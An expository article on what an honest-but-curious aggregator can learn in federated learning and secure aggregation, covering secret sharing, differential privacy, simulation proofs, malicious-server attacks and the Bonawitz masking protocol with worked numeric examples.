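# What an honest-but-curious aggregator can learn in federated and secure aggregation

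## Federated aggregation and the basic tools of protection

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with whoever holds it. Phones, hospitals or banks each compute a result from their own records and send only that result to a central party, which combines what it receives. The same arrangement can be used for simpler tasks, such as counting how often an app crashes across many phones. Because each result is derived from the raw data, the central party may be able to work backwards from it to the data. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that let the central party obtain the sum of the results without being able to read any single one.

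A *client* is a device or institution that holds private data and sends messages derived from it. An *aggregator* is any party that receives clients' messages and combines them, and the *server* is the party that ends up with the final sum. In the simplest systems, one company is both aggregator and server. An *honest-but-curious* aggregator follows the protocol exactly but keeps all the messages it receives and tries to infer private data from them.

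### One round of federated learning

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "federated learning" and its standard algorithm, federated averaging, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. A model is in effect a long list of numbers, called its parameters, and w_t denotes that list at the start of round t. Each round has four steps.

1. The server picks a random set S_t of clients and sends each of them w_t.
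2. Each chosen client k trains the model on its own n_k examples. It takes the examples in small batches b and after each batch moves the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the error: w ← w − η∇ℓ(w; b), where ℓ is the error on the batch, ∇ℓ its gradient and η the step size.
3. The client returns its new parameters, w^k_{t+1}.
4. The server takes a weighted average, in which clients with more data count for more:

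w_{t+1} = Σ_{k∈S_t} (n_k / N_t) · w^k_{t+1}, with N_t = Σ_{k∈S_t} n_k.

If a client with 600 examples returns 0.30 for some parameter and a client with 200 examples returns 0.50, the new value is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.35.

The common starting point in step 1 matters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged their parameters. The averaged network performed badly when the two had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower error on the full training set than either original network.

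In many systems, each client returns only its *update*, the difference x_k = w^k_{t+1} − w_t between its new parameters and the old ones. *DisAgg* (Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues, 2026) describes the round this way. Because the server knows w_t, the update gives it the same information as the new parameters would. In either form, the server needs only the sum of n_k·x_k and the sum of n_k, and it divides the first by the second. Secure aggregation fits the algorithm well because the server doesn't need to see any individual client's update.

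Communication is the main constraint in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues expected clients to upload at 1 megabyte per second or less. One of their image models had 1,663,370 parameters, so at four bytes per parameter each client would upload about 6.7 megabytes per round.

A model update can never contain more information than the data behind it, and it usually contains much less. Even so, an aggregator that sees a single update can sometimes reconstruct training examples from it.

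### Counting: 1,000 clients with a number from 0 to 100

Federated counting does not require a model. The server sends a query, each client returns a number, and the server adds the numbers. For example, 1,000 phones might each report how many times a certain app crashed last month, capped at 100. Each report is a whole number from 0 to 100, so the sum S is between 0 and 100,000. Suppose S is 40,000.

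With no protection, each phone sends its count in seven bits. The answer is exact and the overhead is close to zero, but the aggregator knows every phone's count.

### Additive secret sharing

Additive secret sharing hides each client's count from any single aggregator without changing the sum. Each client splits its count into random-looking pieces, called *shares*, and sends each share to a different aggregator. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) built *Prio*, a system for collecting usage statistics, on this idea. In their basic scheme, each aggregator adds up the shares it has received and publishes the total, and these totals together give the sum of the clients' counts.

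All arithmetic is modulo a fixed integer m, which means keeping only the remainder after division by m. To prevent the sum from wrapping around, m must be larger than the largest possible sum. For three clients with counts up to 100, m = 1,000 is enough, and working modulo 1,000 means keeping the last three digits. Suppose the clients hold 37, 82 and 5. Each client draws a random number from 0 to 999 and sends it to aggregator A, then subtracts that number from its count and sends the result modulo 1,000 to aggregator B.

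| | Count | Share for A | Share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 37 | 614 | 423 |
| Client 2 | 82 | 250 | 832 |
| Client 3 | 5 | 977 | 28 |
| Total modulo 1,000 | 124 | 841 | 283 |

The two totals add up to 1,124, which is 124 modulo 1,000, the correct sum.

Aggregator A learns nothing from 614, because the client drew that number without regard to its count. Aggregator B's share depends on the count but also reveals nothing about it. If B sees 423, the count may be 37 with a draw of 614, but it may just as well be 90 with a draw of 667. For each possible count, exactly one draw produces 423, and every draw has probability 1/1,000. The share is therefore uniformly random whatever the count, so no amount of computing power would help B. The argument extends to more aggregators. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh split each value into s shares, and any s − 1 of them reveal nothing about the value.

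For the 1,000 phones, a modulus of 2^17 = 131,072 is large enough for every possible sum. Each phone then sends two 17-bit numbers, or 34 bits instead of seven. Model updates are decimals, so clients first round them to integers. Mehmood and colleagues found that the rounding harms the model only negligibly when the modulus is at least 2^32. At that size, sending two plain shares of the 1.66-million-parameter model doubles the upload to 13.3 megabytes.

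The weak point is *collusion*, in which several parties pool what they have seen. If A and B combine 614 and 423, they can recover the count, so the two aggregators should be run by organisations with a reason not to collude. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) describes Apple's version, which builds on Prio. Its two aggregators share only totals, and only once a set number of contributions has arrived. Other protocols need only one aggregator, because the clients agree among themselves on random masks that cancel in the sum, but they need extra steps to handle clients that drop out partway through. Plain sharing also doesn't protect against a client that lies. One phone that submits a random number ruins the total, so Prio adds proofs that each hidden value lies in the permitted range.

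### Differential privacy and the Gaussian mechanism

Sharing hides the inputs, but the exact sum it produces can expose a client. Anyone who knows 999 of the counts can subtract them from the sum to get the last one. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh state that Prio does not by itself provide differential privacy, because it adds no noise to its results.

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one client's data can change what an observer sees. Call two sets of inputs neighbours if they differ in the data of one client. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours x and x′ and every set E of possible outputs,

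Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, any output is at most e ≈ 2.72 times as likely under one input as under its neighbour. An observer who initially thinks a client is equally likely to hold 0 or 100 can then become at most 73% sure of either value. The parameter δ allows for rare failures of that bound. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) advises keeping δ far below 1/n for n clients because, in the worst case, a procedure could fully expose each client with probability δ, or δn clients on average. With δ = 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 clients, that is an average of one exposure per thousand runs.

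The definition of differential privacy implies that later computation on the output cannot weaken the guarantee, but repeated releases do. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε and δ add up, so ten monthly counts released at ε = 1 each have a total ε of 10.

The amount of noise the guarantee requires depends on the *sensitivity* Δ, the most that one client can change the quantity in question. The cap of 100 makes Δ = 100. Without it, a single phone could report any number, Δ would be infinite, and no finite amount of noise would be enough. Authors differ on whether neighbouring datasets are formed by removing a client, setting its value to zero, or changing its value to any other permitted one. For values between −1 and 1, the last convention gives twice the sensitivity of the other two, but for counts from 0 to 100 all three give 100.

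The Gaussian mechanism adds to the true sum a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The textbook setting is σ = Δ√(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε, which for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ comes to 530. Balle and Wang (2018) showed in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* that this is more than necessary. They proved that the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when

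Φ(Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) − e^ε · Φ(−Δ/2σ − εσ/Δ) ≤ δ,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. One client can shift the curve of possible outputs by at most Δ. The left-hand side is the probability by which the shifted curve exceeds e^ε times the original, in the tail where it does so. Solving for σ gives 422, which cuts the variance by over a third.

The server thus publishes 40,000 plus noise that is within about 830 of zero 95% of the time, or roughly 2% of the sum. The noise has a standard deviation of 422, more than four times any single count. The standard deviation doesn't depend on the number of clients, so a million phones would need the same noise on a sum of about 40 million.

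### Who adds the noise

The calculation so far assumes a trusted curator who sees every count and adds noise before publishing anything. This *central* model offers no protection against an honest-but-curious curator. In the *local* model, each client adds enough noise to fully protect its own message, whoever reads it. In the *distributed* model, each client adds only part of the noise, and a protocol such as secret sharing reveals only the full sum. For the 1,000 phones, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the models compare as follows, with noise given as standard deviations.

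| Model | Noise per client | Noise in the sum | Relative to a sum of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | none | 422 | 1% |
| Local | 422 | 13,345 | 33% |
| Distributed | 13.3 | 422 | 1% |

The local figure is so large because the variances of independent noise add up, as *Multi-Central Differential Privacy* (2020) points out. A thousand noises of size 422 make a total of size 422 × √1,000. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) gives the known bounds for a sum of n bits, where the error is of order 1/ε in the central model and at least order √n/ε for any local method. In an example from Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, a million phones each report whether they have a sensitive app, and each flips its answer with probability 0.49. If 1% of them have the app, the company will wrongly conclude about a third of the time that none do. That flipping rate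 corresponds to a very strict ε of 0.04, but the example shows how slowly extra clients make up for local noise.

The distributed model divides the noise among the phones. Since 1,000 noises of size σ/√1,000 sum to a noise of size σ, each phone adds noise of size 13.3 to its count, splits the result into shares and sends them off. The idea goes back to *Our Data, Ourselves* (2006), in which Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues gave protocols for participants to generate the noise jointly, without a trusted administrator. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) adapted it to federated learning and came close to the accuracy of central noise with 16 bits per value. In the experiments of *Distributed HDMM* (2025) on batches of statistical queries, distributed noise nearly matched the central model, while local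 noise gave roughly ten times the error. According to the survey *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), Google and Apple have both demonstrated distributed techniques at large scale.

The distributed model's guarantee depends on the aggregation protocol. Noise of size 13.3 hardly protects a message on its own. An aggregator that read the message could tell a count of 10 from a count of 90 and be wrong only about once in 700 tries. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) warns that the local and distributed models give different guarantees even at the same ε, because the distributed model rests on stronger assumptions. *Infinitely Divisible Noise in the Low Privacy Regime* (2021) adds that when encryption hides the messages, the guarantee holds only against an observer with limited computing power.

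### Two arrangements that share the name "two-layer"

Researchers use "two-layer" for two quite different ways of placing parties between the clients and the server.

In a split arrangement, each client divides its message between two separate parties. Vepakomma (2026) proposes one in *Combinatorial Privacy*. A client with count 37 might draw the noise value 210, send 247 to an aggregator and send 210 to a *noise aggregator*, which receives only noise. Each party sends a single total to the server, which subtracts the noise total from the other to get the exact sum. (The scheme also multiplies each count by a public constant, which the server divides out at the end.) This resembles additive sharing with two aggregators, and it fails in the same way if the two parties pool their records. However, a share modulo m is uniformly random, while ordinary noise makes some values likelier than others,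 so the aggregator may learn something about the count from 247.

In a relay arrangement, clients' messages reach the server through intermediate aggregators called *relays*. With 20 relays serving 50 phones each, the server receives 20 messages instead of 1,000. *On the Capacity of Hierarchical Secure Aggregation with Groupwise Keys* (2026) analyses this layout as a three-layer network (clients, relays and server) with two hops. Its security definition requires that a relay learn nothing about the inputs from the messages it receives, and that the server learn nothing beyond the overall sum. The second condition rules out relays that simply forward their group totals, because the server would then know 20 partial sums.

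A relay that receives bare counts can read all 50 without colluding with anyone, whereas in the split arrangement neither party ever holds a bare count. Relaying alone reduces the server's traffic but hides nothing from the relay, so clients have to mask their messages before sending them.

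## The threat model and the measures of leakage

An honest-but-curious aggregator may store messages for years, compare them across months and combine them with outside knowledge, but it must not alter or omit any. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017), a tutorial on security proofs, calls such parties semi-honest and notes that they must also choose their random numbers at random. For federated learning, *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) adds that the server doesn't change the model, the error function or the training procedure, or interfere with the clients' software.

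TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation* finds the honest-but-curious model a good fit for service providers, which process data lawfully but have reasons to infer more than they need. The model also covers a thief who copies the logs of a server that follows the protocol, because the thief sees only what that server recorded.

### What the model takes for granted

**Authenticated channels.** A client has to be able to verify whom it is communicating with. An attacker who can pose as both aggregators receives both of a client's shares and can add them to recover its value. Encryption doesn't help if the client encrypts to the attacker's key. In single-server protocols, the server has to authenticate its clients, and the clients have to authenticate each other. Otherwise the server could run a round with one real client and 999 fictitious ones, then subtract the made-up counts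 from the total, leaving the real client's count. To prevent this, such protocols assume a public-key infrastructure, a trusted directory that ties each key to a real client, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) explain in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*.

The threat model assumes that clients follow the protocol. A phone that reports a false count harms only the total, but a phone that skips its noise weakens the privacy of the other phones. If 500 of the 1,000 phones in the distributed model add no noise, the noise in the sum falls from 422 to 298, and ε for the honest phones rises from 1 to about 1.46.

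Colluding clients can weaken the protection that noise provides without breaking any rule, because they know the noise they added and can subtract it. The single-server protocol that Bonawitz and colleagues published in 2017 tolerates just under a third of the clients colluding with a malicious server, or 333 of 1,000. If that many pool their records with the server, noise of size 345 remains and ε is about 1.25. Without noise, the colluders can subtract their own counts from the exact sum to get everyone else's total. No cryptography can prevent this, since it requires only the sum and the colluders' own inputs. The usual model also fixes the set of colluders before the protocol starts, so it doesn't cover an attacker who watches the protocol before choosing which clients to corrupt.

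Secret sharing and the noise aggregator both depend on a second party that keeps its records to itself. A merger, a court order or a common cloud provider could bring the two parties' records together years later, and every stored pair of shares would then reveal a count. Adding aggregators makes this less likely.

### The view and the simulator

A party's *view* is everything it sees while the protocol runs: its input, its random numbers and the messages it receives. The view doesn't list the output separately, because the party can compute it from the rest. The joint view of colluding parties combines their individual views. In the three-client example, aggregator A has no input and draws no random numbers, so its view consists of the shares 614, 250 and 977, plus the total of 283 that aggregator B publishes.

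A protocol is secure against an honest-but-curious party if that party could have produced its view by itself, knowing only its own input and output. To prove security, one writes a program called a *simulator*, which receives only the input and output and produces a fake view. If nobody can tell fake views from real ones, then anything the party can work out from its real view it could also have worked out from its input and output alone.

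Lindell explains that the definition is indirect because "the party learns nothing" is hard to state precisely when the party may already know something, such as that an encrypted message is in English. Comparing a real view with a fake one avoids this problem, since the party has the same prior knowledge in both cases.

### A simulation proof for a sum of shares

The three clients hold 37, 82 and 5, arithmetic is modulo 1,000, and the sum is 124. The simulator for aggregator A receives only the sum and the number of clients.

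1. It draws three numbers uniformly from 0 to 999 to serve as fake shares, say 105, 940 and 377. They add up to 1,422, which is 422 modulo 1,000.
2. It works out which total B would have to publish for the sum to come out right: 124 − 422 = −298, which is 702 modulo 1,000.
3. It prints the fake view (105, 940, 377; 702).

The clients drew the real shares uniformly and independently of their counts, so each of the billion possible triples has probability 10⁻⁹. The fake shares have the same distribution. B's real total equals the sum minus A's total, modulo 1,000, and the simulator computes the fake total with the same formula. The real and fake views therefore have exactly the same distribution for any three counts that add up to 124.

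The same simulator works for B. B's shares are counts minus uniform draws, so they are uniform too. For a separate server that receives only the two totals, the simulator draws one total at random and computes the other. The argument is the same for 1,000 phones with a modulus of 2^17.

The proof fails if A and B collude. The simulator would then have to produce pairs of shares that add up to each client's count, and the sum of 124 doesn't determine those counts. If A colludes only with client 3, the simulator also receives that client's count of 5 and random draw, and the proof still holds. A and client 3 learn that the other clients' counts total 119, but they can compute that from 124 and 5 alone.

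The proof works for every possible sum, including 300, where the simulator produces a perfect fake view even though A knows that all three clients hold 100. Simulation shows that the view reveals nothing beyond the sum, but not how much the sum itself reveals. The same limitation applies in machine learning. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026) note in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey in security research) that even when several parties train a model on encrypted data, attackers can extract memorised training data from its outputs.

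If the output includes random noise, the requirement is stricter because the fake view must match the real one jointly with all parties' outputs. Suppose aggregator A draws the noise for the whole sum and the server publishes the noisy result. A simulator can easily imitate A's noise value by itself, since it is just a random number. But only the real noise gives the exact sum when subtracted from the published result. A test that uses both the noise and the result can therefore distinguish the real view from the fake one, so the protocol fails the requirement.

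### Differential privacy of the view

Secure computation and differential privacy address different problems. Meisingseth and Rechberger (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of ways to combine them, put it like this: the first concerns how to compute something privately, and the second what one can compute privately. To join the two, one applies the differential privacy condition to the view instead of the published result. For a set C of colluding parties, the protocol is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all inputs x and x′ that differ in the data of one client outside C, and every set E of possible joint views,

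Pr[View_C(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[View_C(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

Differential privacy of a party's view is a stronger requirement than differential privacy of the output. It implies privacy of the output, because the party computes the output from its view, but the converse doesn't hold. With a trusted curator, the published total satisfies differential privacy at ε = 1, but the curator's view contains the number 37 in plain form. In the distributed model, aggregator A sees uniform shares and a noisy total. The shares add no information, so the guarantee for the total extends to A's whole view. A claim of differential privacy is therefore incomplete unless it names the party or coalition it protects against.

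### What ε, δ and μ allow an attacker

For Gaussian noise, the guarantee depends only on the ratio μ = Δ/σ, the most that one client can shift the sum divided by the size of the noise. In terms of μ, Balle and Wang's condition says that the smallest δ for a given ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

The two terms correspond to an attack. Suppose the noise has size 100, so that μ = 1, and the attacker knows every count but one. It subtracts the known counts from the noisy sum and has to decide whether the last phone holds 0 or 100. It guesses 100 whenever the remainder is above 150, the point at which a remainder is e times as likely under 100 as under 0. If the phone holds 100, the guess is right with probability Φ(−0.5) = 0.309, the *true positive rate*. If the phone holds 0, the guess is wrong with probability Φ(−1.5) = 0.067, the *false positive rate*. The formula gives

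δ(1) = 0.309 − 2.718 × 0.067 = 0.127.

So δ(ε) is the most by which an attacker's true positive rate can exceed e^ε times its false positive rate. An attacker with false positive rate α therefore has a true positive rate of at most e^ε·α + δ, which is the limit that *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) starts from. When α is high, a second limit, 1 − e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α), is tighter.

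Dong and colleagues replace the pair (ε, δ) with the whole curve of achievable error rates. Under μ-Gaussian differential privacy, distinguishing two neighbouring inputs is at least as hard as distinguishing two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose means lie μ apart. At a false positive rate of α, the true positive rate is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For the 1,000 phones with noise of 422 in the sum, μ is 0.237, and the two limits compare as follows.

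| False positive rate | Highest true positive rate from ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ | Highest true positive rate from μ = 0.237 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 8.0% |
| 50% | 82% | 59% |

Both columns describe the same noise. The pair (1, 10⁻⁶) is one point on the curve δ(ε), while μ determines the whole curve. *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) states the general rule that a procedure satisfies a collection of (ε, δ) guarantees exactly when it satisfies the single error-rate curve that combines them.

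The difference grows when the server repeats the query. Ten monthly counts with independent noise give μ = 0.237 × √10 = 0.749. At δ = 10⁻⁵ that corresponds to ε of about 3.1, well below the 10 obtained by adding the monthly ε values. Dong and colleagues also prove that the combined guarantee of many small releases approaches the Gaussian form even when the noise isn't Gaussian, so μ is a convenient unit for training runs with thousands of rounds.

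### Masks that rest on cryptographic assumptions

The simulation proof above holds against an aggregator with unlimited computing power, because the shares are truly uniform. Single-server protocols usually give up this guarantee because a truly uniform mask must be as long as the message it hides. For a model with 1.66 million parameters at 32 bits each, every mask would take 53 million bits, and both clients in a pair would need the same mask. Instead, the two clients agree on a short seed of, say, 128 bits, and each expands it with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program whose long output no efficient test can distinguish from uniform randomness.

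A 128-bit seed can produce only 2^128 different masks, so an aggregator with unlimited computing power could try them all and keep the one that leaves a plausible model update. Nobody can carry out 2^128 trials, but the masked message still fails the ordinary definition of differential privacy, which must hold against every possible test of the view, however much computation the test takes.

*Computational differential privacy* restricts the condition to tests that an attacker could feasibly run. For every efficient program T that reads the view and answers 0 or 1,

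Pr[T(View_C(x)) = 1] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(View_C(x′)) = 1] + δ,

provided the seeds are long enough. A stricter version requires a truly differentially private procedure whose output no efficient program can tell from the view. Meisingseth and Rechberger report a separation between the two under plausible assumptions, but know of no practical task where the difference matters. Their advice is to claim the strongest version that the proof technique readily gives.

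When there are more than two parties and most of them are honest, they can securely compute any efficiently computable function without cryptographic assumptions. Two parties who distrust each other need such assumptions even to securely compute the AND of two bits.

The protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues has only a computational guarantee because its masks come from pseudorandom generators, though TU Berlin describes it as information-theoretic, meaning secure against unlimited computing power. An aggregator that never deletes anything can therefore wait for faster computers or a flaw in the cryptography. Two-aggregator sharing also relies on computational security in practice. Its shares are perfectly random, but they travel over encrypted links, and only the encryption protects them from someone who records both links.

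### Worst-case and average-case measures

ε and μ are worst-case measures. They limit what any attacker can conclude about any client, even one who knows all the other counts and needs only to tell 0 from 100. Average-case measures describe a typical client and an attacker with stated prior knowledge.

*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which the view reduces the attacker's uncertainty about a count. The *error of the best estimate* is how far off the attacker's best guess is on average. *Attack success* is how often a particular attack works when run.

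Suppose a phone is equally likely to hold any count from 0 to 100, which gives 6.66 bits of uncertainty. A blind guess of 50 has a root-mean-square error of 29.2. The table compares three protections against an attacker who knows all the other counts. In the last row, a faulty system hides the count perfectly 99 times out of 100 and reveals it the remaining time. For the Gaussian rows, the mutual information is an upper bound. The error in those rows comes from a simple estimate that pulls the observed value towards 50, so the best estimate's error would be no larger.

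| Protection | Mutual information | Error of the estimate | ε at δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of 422 in the sum | 0.003 bits | 29.1 | 1 |
| Noise of 13.3 on the phone's own message | 1.26 bits | 12.1 | 63 |
| Full disclosure 1 time in 100 | 0.067 bits | 29.0 | none |

The faulty system looks as safe as the noisy sum in terms of estimation error, but it offers no protection under ε because it completely exposes one client in 100. Average measures suit questions about total leakage across a population, but they can hide a small number of complete exposures.

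Measured leakage also depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. If all 1,000 counts are independent and uniform, and the attacker knows nothing else, the exact sum reveals about 0.0007 bits about one phone. An attacker who knows the other 999 counts learns all 6.66 bits from the same sum. For this reason, TU Berlin defines the aim of secure aggregation relative to the sum: the attacker's view should carry exactly as much information about a client as the sum does.

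A successful attack proves that a leak exists, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker chose a poor method. Valadi and colleagues distinguish attacks under worst-case conditions from attacks under realistic ones. They conclude that an honest-but-curious server is unlikely to reconstruct images from the updates of modern vision models. Their result doesn't cover attackers who have a generative model for data like the clients', and they leave open whether it extends beyond images.

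The choice of leakage measure has practical consequences. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy authority concluded that the providers' local model weights might expose patient data, and the providers didn't extend the project. A differential privacy guarantee would have given the authority an upper limit on leakage to judge, though the added noise would have reduced accuracy somewhat.

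### Servers that deviate from the protocol

Security against honest-but-curious parties does not guarantee security once a party departs from the protocol. Lindell's example is oblivious transfer, in which a sender holds two bits and a receiver obtains one without revealing which. The receiver sends two numbers and is supposed to know the secret inverse of only one. If it constructs both from inverses it knows, it learns both bits, and the sender cannot detect this.

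Pasquini and colleagues found a similar weakness in the combination of federated learning and secure aggregation. Secure aggregation protects the inputs to the sum, but in federated learning those inputs depend on the model that the server sends out. A malicious server can send the real model to one target client and a crafted model to everyone else. Many networks contain units that output zero, and stop learning, whenever their input is zero or less. The crafted model forces these units into that state, so the other clients compute updates of exactly zero, whatever their data, and the sum equals the target's update.

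In the counting example, the equivalent is for the server to ask 999 phones how often a non-existent app crashed and one phone about the real app, so that the sum is that phone's count.

The attack needs only one round and no colluding clients, and it works for any number of clients, even if the aggregation protocol is perfectly secure. The server still learns only the sum, as the simulation proof guarantees, but the proof assumes that the clients' inputs are fixed in advance. A subtler variant by Pasquini and colleagues suppresses as few as two parameters in the other clients' models and tests whether the target holds a particular record.

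Noise protects against a malicious server only if the clients add it, because a server that is supposed to add noise after summing can skip that step. If each of the 1,000 phones adds its own portion, the isolated count still carries noise of size 422, and the limits in the table of true positive rates still apply. But the server knows that whatever it learns comes from the target. Pasquini and colleagues therefore argue that distributed noise may keep the content of an update private but no longer hides whose it is.

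Valadi and colleagues cite evidence that clients can detect a tampered model. Pasquini and colleagues agree for the cruder attack, where clients could notice that an update is exactly zero and refuse to continue. But they doubt that clients could spot the two-parameter variant, because honest training also produces many zeros.

It is more reliable to check that all clients received the same model, which the survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) also recommends. Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to do it:

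- Clients exchange signed fingerprints of the model and stop if any differ. This can add a round of communication, during which phones may go offline.
- Clients derive their masks from both the shared seed and the model. If one client adds the mask F(s, w) and its partner subtracts F(s, w′), the masks cancel only when the models w and w′ are the same. Otherwise the server gets a meaningless sum. This takes no extra round.

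Later systems build in a check of this kind. In *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025), clients send authentication codes for the model to intermediate servers. The scheme detects inconsistent models as long as one intermediate server and two clients are honest, but it adds some communication. Of the five earlier masking protocols in the paper's comparison, only Flamingo could detect the attack. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (2025) adds a check at the end of the round. Three servers each compute a fingerprint of the updated model and stop if the fingerprints differ, so no single server can tamper with the result unnoticed.

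These checks don't stop a server from sending the same harmful model to everyone. Consistency checks also depend on the public-key infrastructure, without which the server could forge the clients' messages to each other. They don't suit asynchronous training either, in which clients legitimately work on different versions of the model. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) notes that protocols able to verify the aggregation itself still have high overhead for models with billions of parameters.

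## Hiding each share with uniform random masks

Adding a uniform random mask to a count hides it completely, as in additive secret sharing. The difficulty is letting the server remove the masks from the total but not from any single message. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) does this with one server by having clients choose masks that cancel when summed.

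### Masks that cancel in the sum

Each pair of clients agrees on a random number. The client with the lower index adds it to its value and the other client subtracts it. Take the three clients with counts 37, 82 and 5 again, with arithmetic modulo 1,000. Suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 341, clients 1 and 3 on 908, and clients 2 and 3 on 127.

- Client 1 uploads 37 + 341 + 908 = 1,286, which is 286.
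- Client 2 uploads 82 − 341 + 127 = −132, which is 868.
- Client 3 uploads 5 − 908 − 127 = −1,030, which is 970.

The uploads add up to 2,124, or 124 modulo 1,000. Each mask appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the masks cancel and only the sum of the counts remains.

Phones usually cannot connect to each other directly, so they have to agree on these numbers through the server, which must not learn them. They can do this with Diffie–Hellman key agreement. One client picks a secret exponent a and publishes g^a, and another picks b and publishes g^b, in a group where nobody can feasibly work back from g^a to a. Both clients can compute g^(ab), but an observer who has seen only g^a and g^b cannot. In a toy version with g = 5 and arithmetic modulo 23, the secrets 6 and 15 give the public numbers 8 and 19, and both clients compute 2.

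To mask a model update, each pair of clients hashes its shared secret into a short seed, and both clients use the same pseudorandom generator to expand the seed into a mask as long as the update.

### Dropouts and late messages

Suppose client 3 agrees on its masks and then loses its connection before uploading. The server holds 286 and 868, which add up to 154 modulo 1,000. This total still contains the masks 908 and 127, which client 3's upload would have cancelled. The two masks add up to 35 modulo 1,000, and subtracting 35 from 154 gives 119, the correct sum of 37 and 82.

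The server could ask clients 1 and 2 for the seeds they share with client 3, but they might drop out before answering, and the server would then have to recover their masks too. In the worst case this takes as many rounds as there are clients. Bonawitz and colleagues avoid this by having each client distribute shares of its secret key to all the others in advance. They use Shamir's secret sharing, in which any t of n shares are enough to reconstruct the secret but t − 1 reveal nothing about it. When a client drops out, the server collects shares of its key from any t others, reconstructs the key, and combines it with the other clients' public keys to recompute the missing masks.

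This fix creates a new leak. Suppose client 3 was only slow, and its upload of 970 arrives after the server has rebuilt 908 and 127. The server can then compute 970 + 908 + 127 = 2,005. Modulo 1,000, this is 5, the client's exact count. The server learns this without breaking any rule.

The remedy is a second mask, called a self-mask, which each client draws alone. Suppose the three self-masks are 450, 273 and 619.

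| | Count | Pairwise masks | Self-mask | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client 1 | 37 | +341 + 908 | 450 | 736 |
| Client 2 | 82 | −341 + 127 | 273 | 141 |
| Client 3 | 5 | −908 − 127 | 619 | 589 |

If client 3's message now arrives late, the server gets 589 + 908 + 127 = 1,624, or 624 modulo 1,000. That is 5 + 619, and the server doesn't know 619. Clients also distribute shares of their self-masks, but for any given client the others release shares of either its key or its self-mask, never both.

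The complete protocol for an honest-but-curious server has four rounds.

1. Each client generates two Diffie–Hellman key pairs, one for masks and one for encryption. It sends the public keys to the server, which forwards the full list to everyone.
2. Each client u draws a random seed b_u for its self-mask. It splits b_u and its secret mask key into shares, encrypts each share for its recipient and sends them to the server for delivery.
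3. Each client uploads its masked vector, where x_u is its input, s_{u,v} the seed it shares with client v, PRG the pseudorandom generator and R the modulus:

 y_u = x_u + PRG(b_u) + Σ_{v>u} PRG(s_{u,v}) − Σ_{v<u} PRG(s_{u,v}) (mod R).

4. The server announces which clients have uploaded. Each remaining client returns its shares of the self-mask seeds of those clients, and its shares of the mask keys of the clients that dropped out before uploading. With t shares of each secret, the server rebuilds the masks and subtracts them.

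Clients use separate key pairs for pairwise masking and for encrypting shares. If they used one key pair for both, the server could rebuild a dropped client's key, decrypt the shares that client had sent out, and recover its self-mask as well.

In the example with t = 2, clients 1 and 2 can finish the round after client 3 drops out. To share its self-mask of 450, client 1 picks a random slope, say 383, and evaluates the line 450 + 383z modulo the prime 1,009. The values at z = 1, 2 and 3 are 833, 207 and 590, which are the shares for clients 1, 2 and 3. The server receives 833 and 207 and computes 2 × 833 − 207 = 1,459, which is 450 modulo 1,009. A single share reveals nothing about the secret, because each possible secret has exactly one slope that gives that share. For a general threshold t, the line becomes a polynomial of degree t − 1.

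The server adds the two uploads (736 + 141 = 877), subtracts the self-masks 450 and 273 to get 154, and then subtracts the 35 due to client 3 to get 119. A client that drops out after uploading still counts towards the sum, because the other clients hold shares of its self-mask seed.

### What the server sees

The server's view consists of the public keys, the encrypted shares, the masked uploads, the list of clients that responded in each round and the shares released in the last round. In the example, the server can subtract the masks it knows from the two uploads. From client 1's 736 it subtracts 450 and 908 and gets 378. From client 2's 141 it subtracts 273 and 127 and gets 741. The only mask left is the 341 that clients 1 and 2 share. The pair (378, 741) is therefore uniform among all pairs that add up to 119, and a simulator that knows only the sum can draw such a pair.

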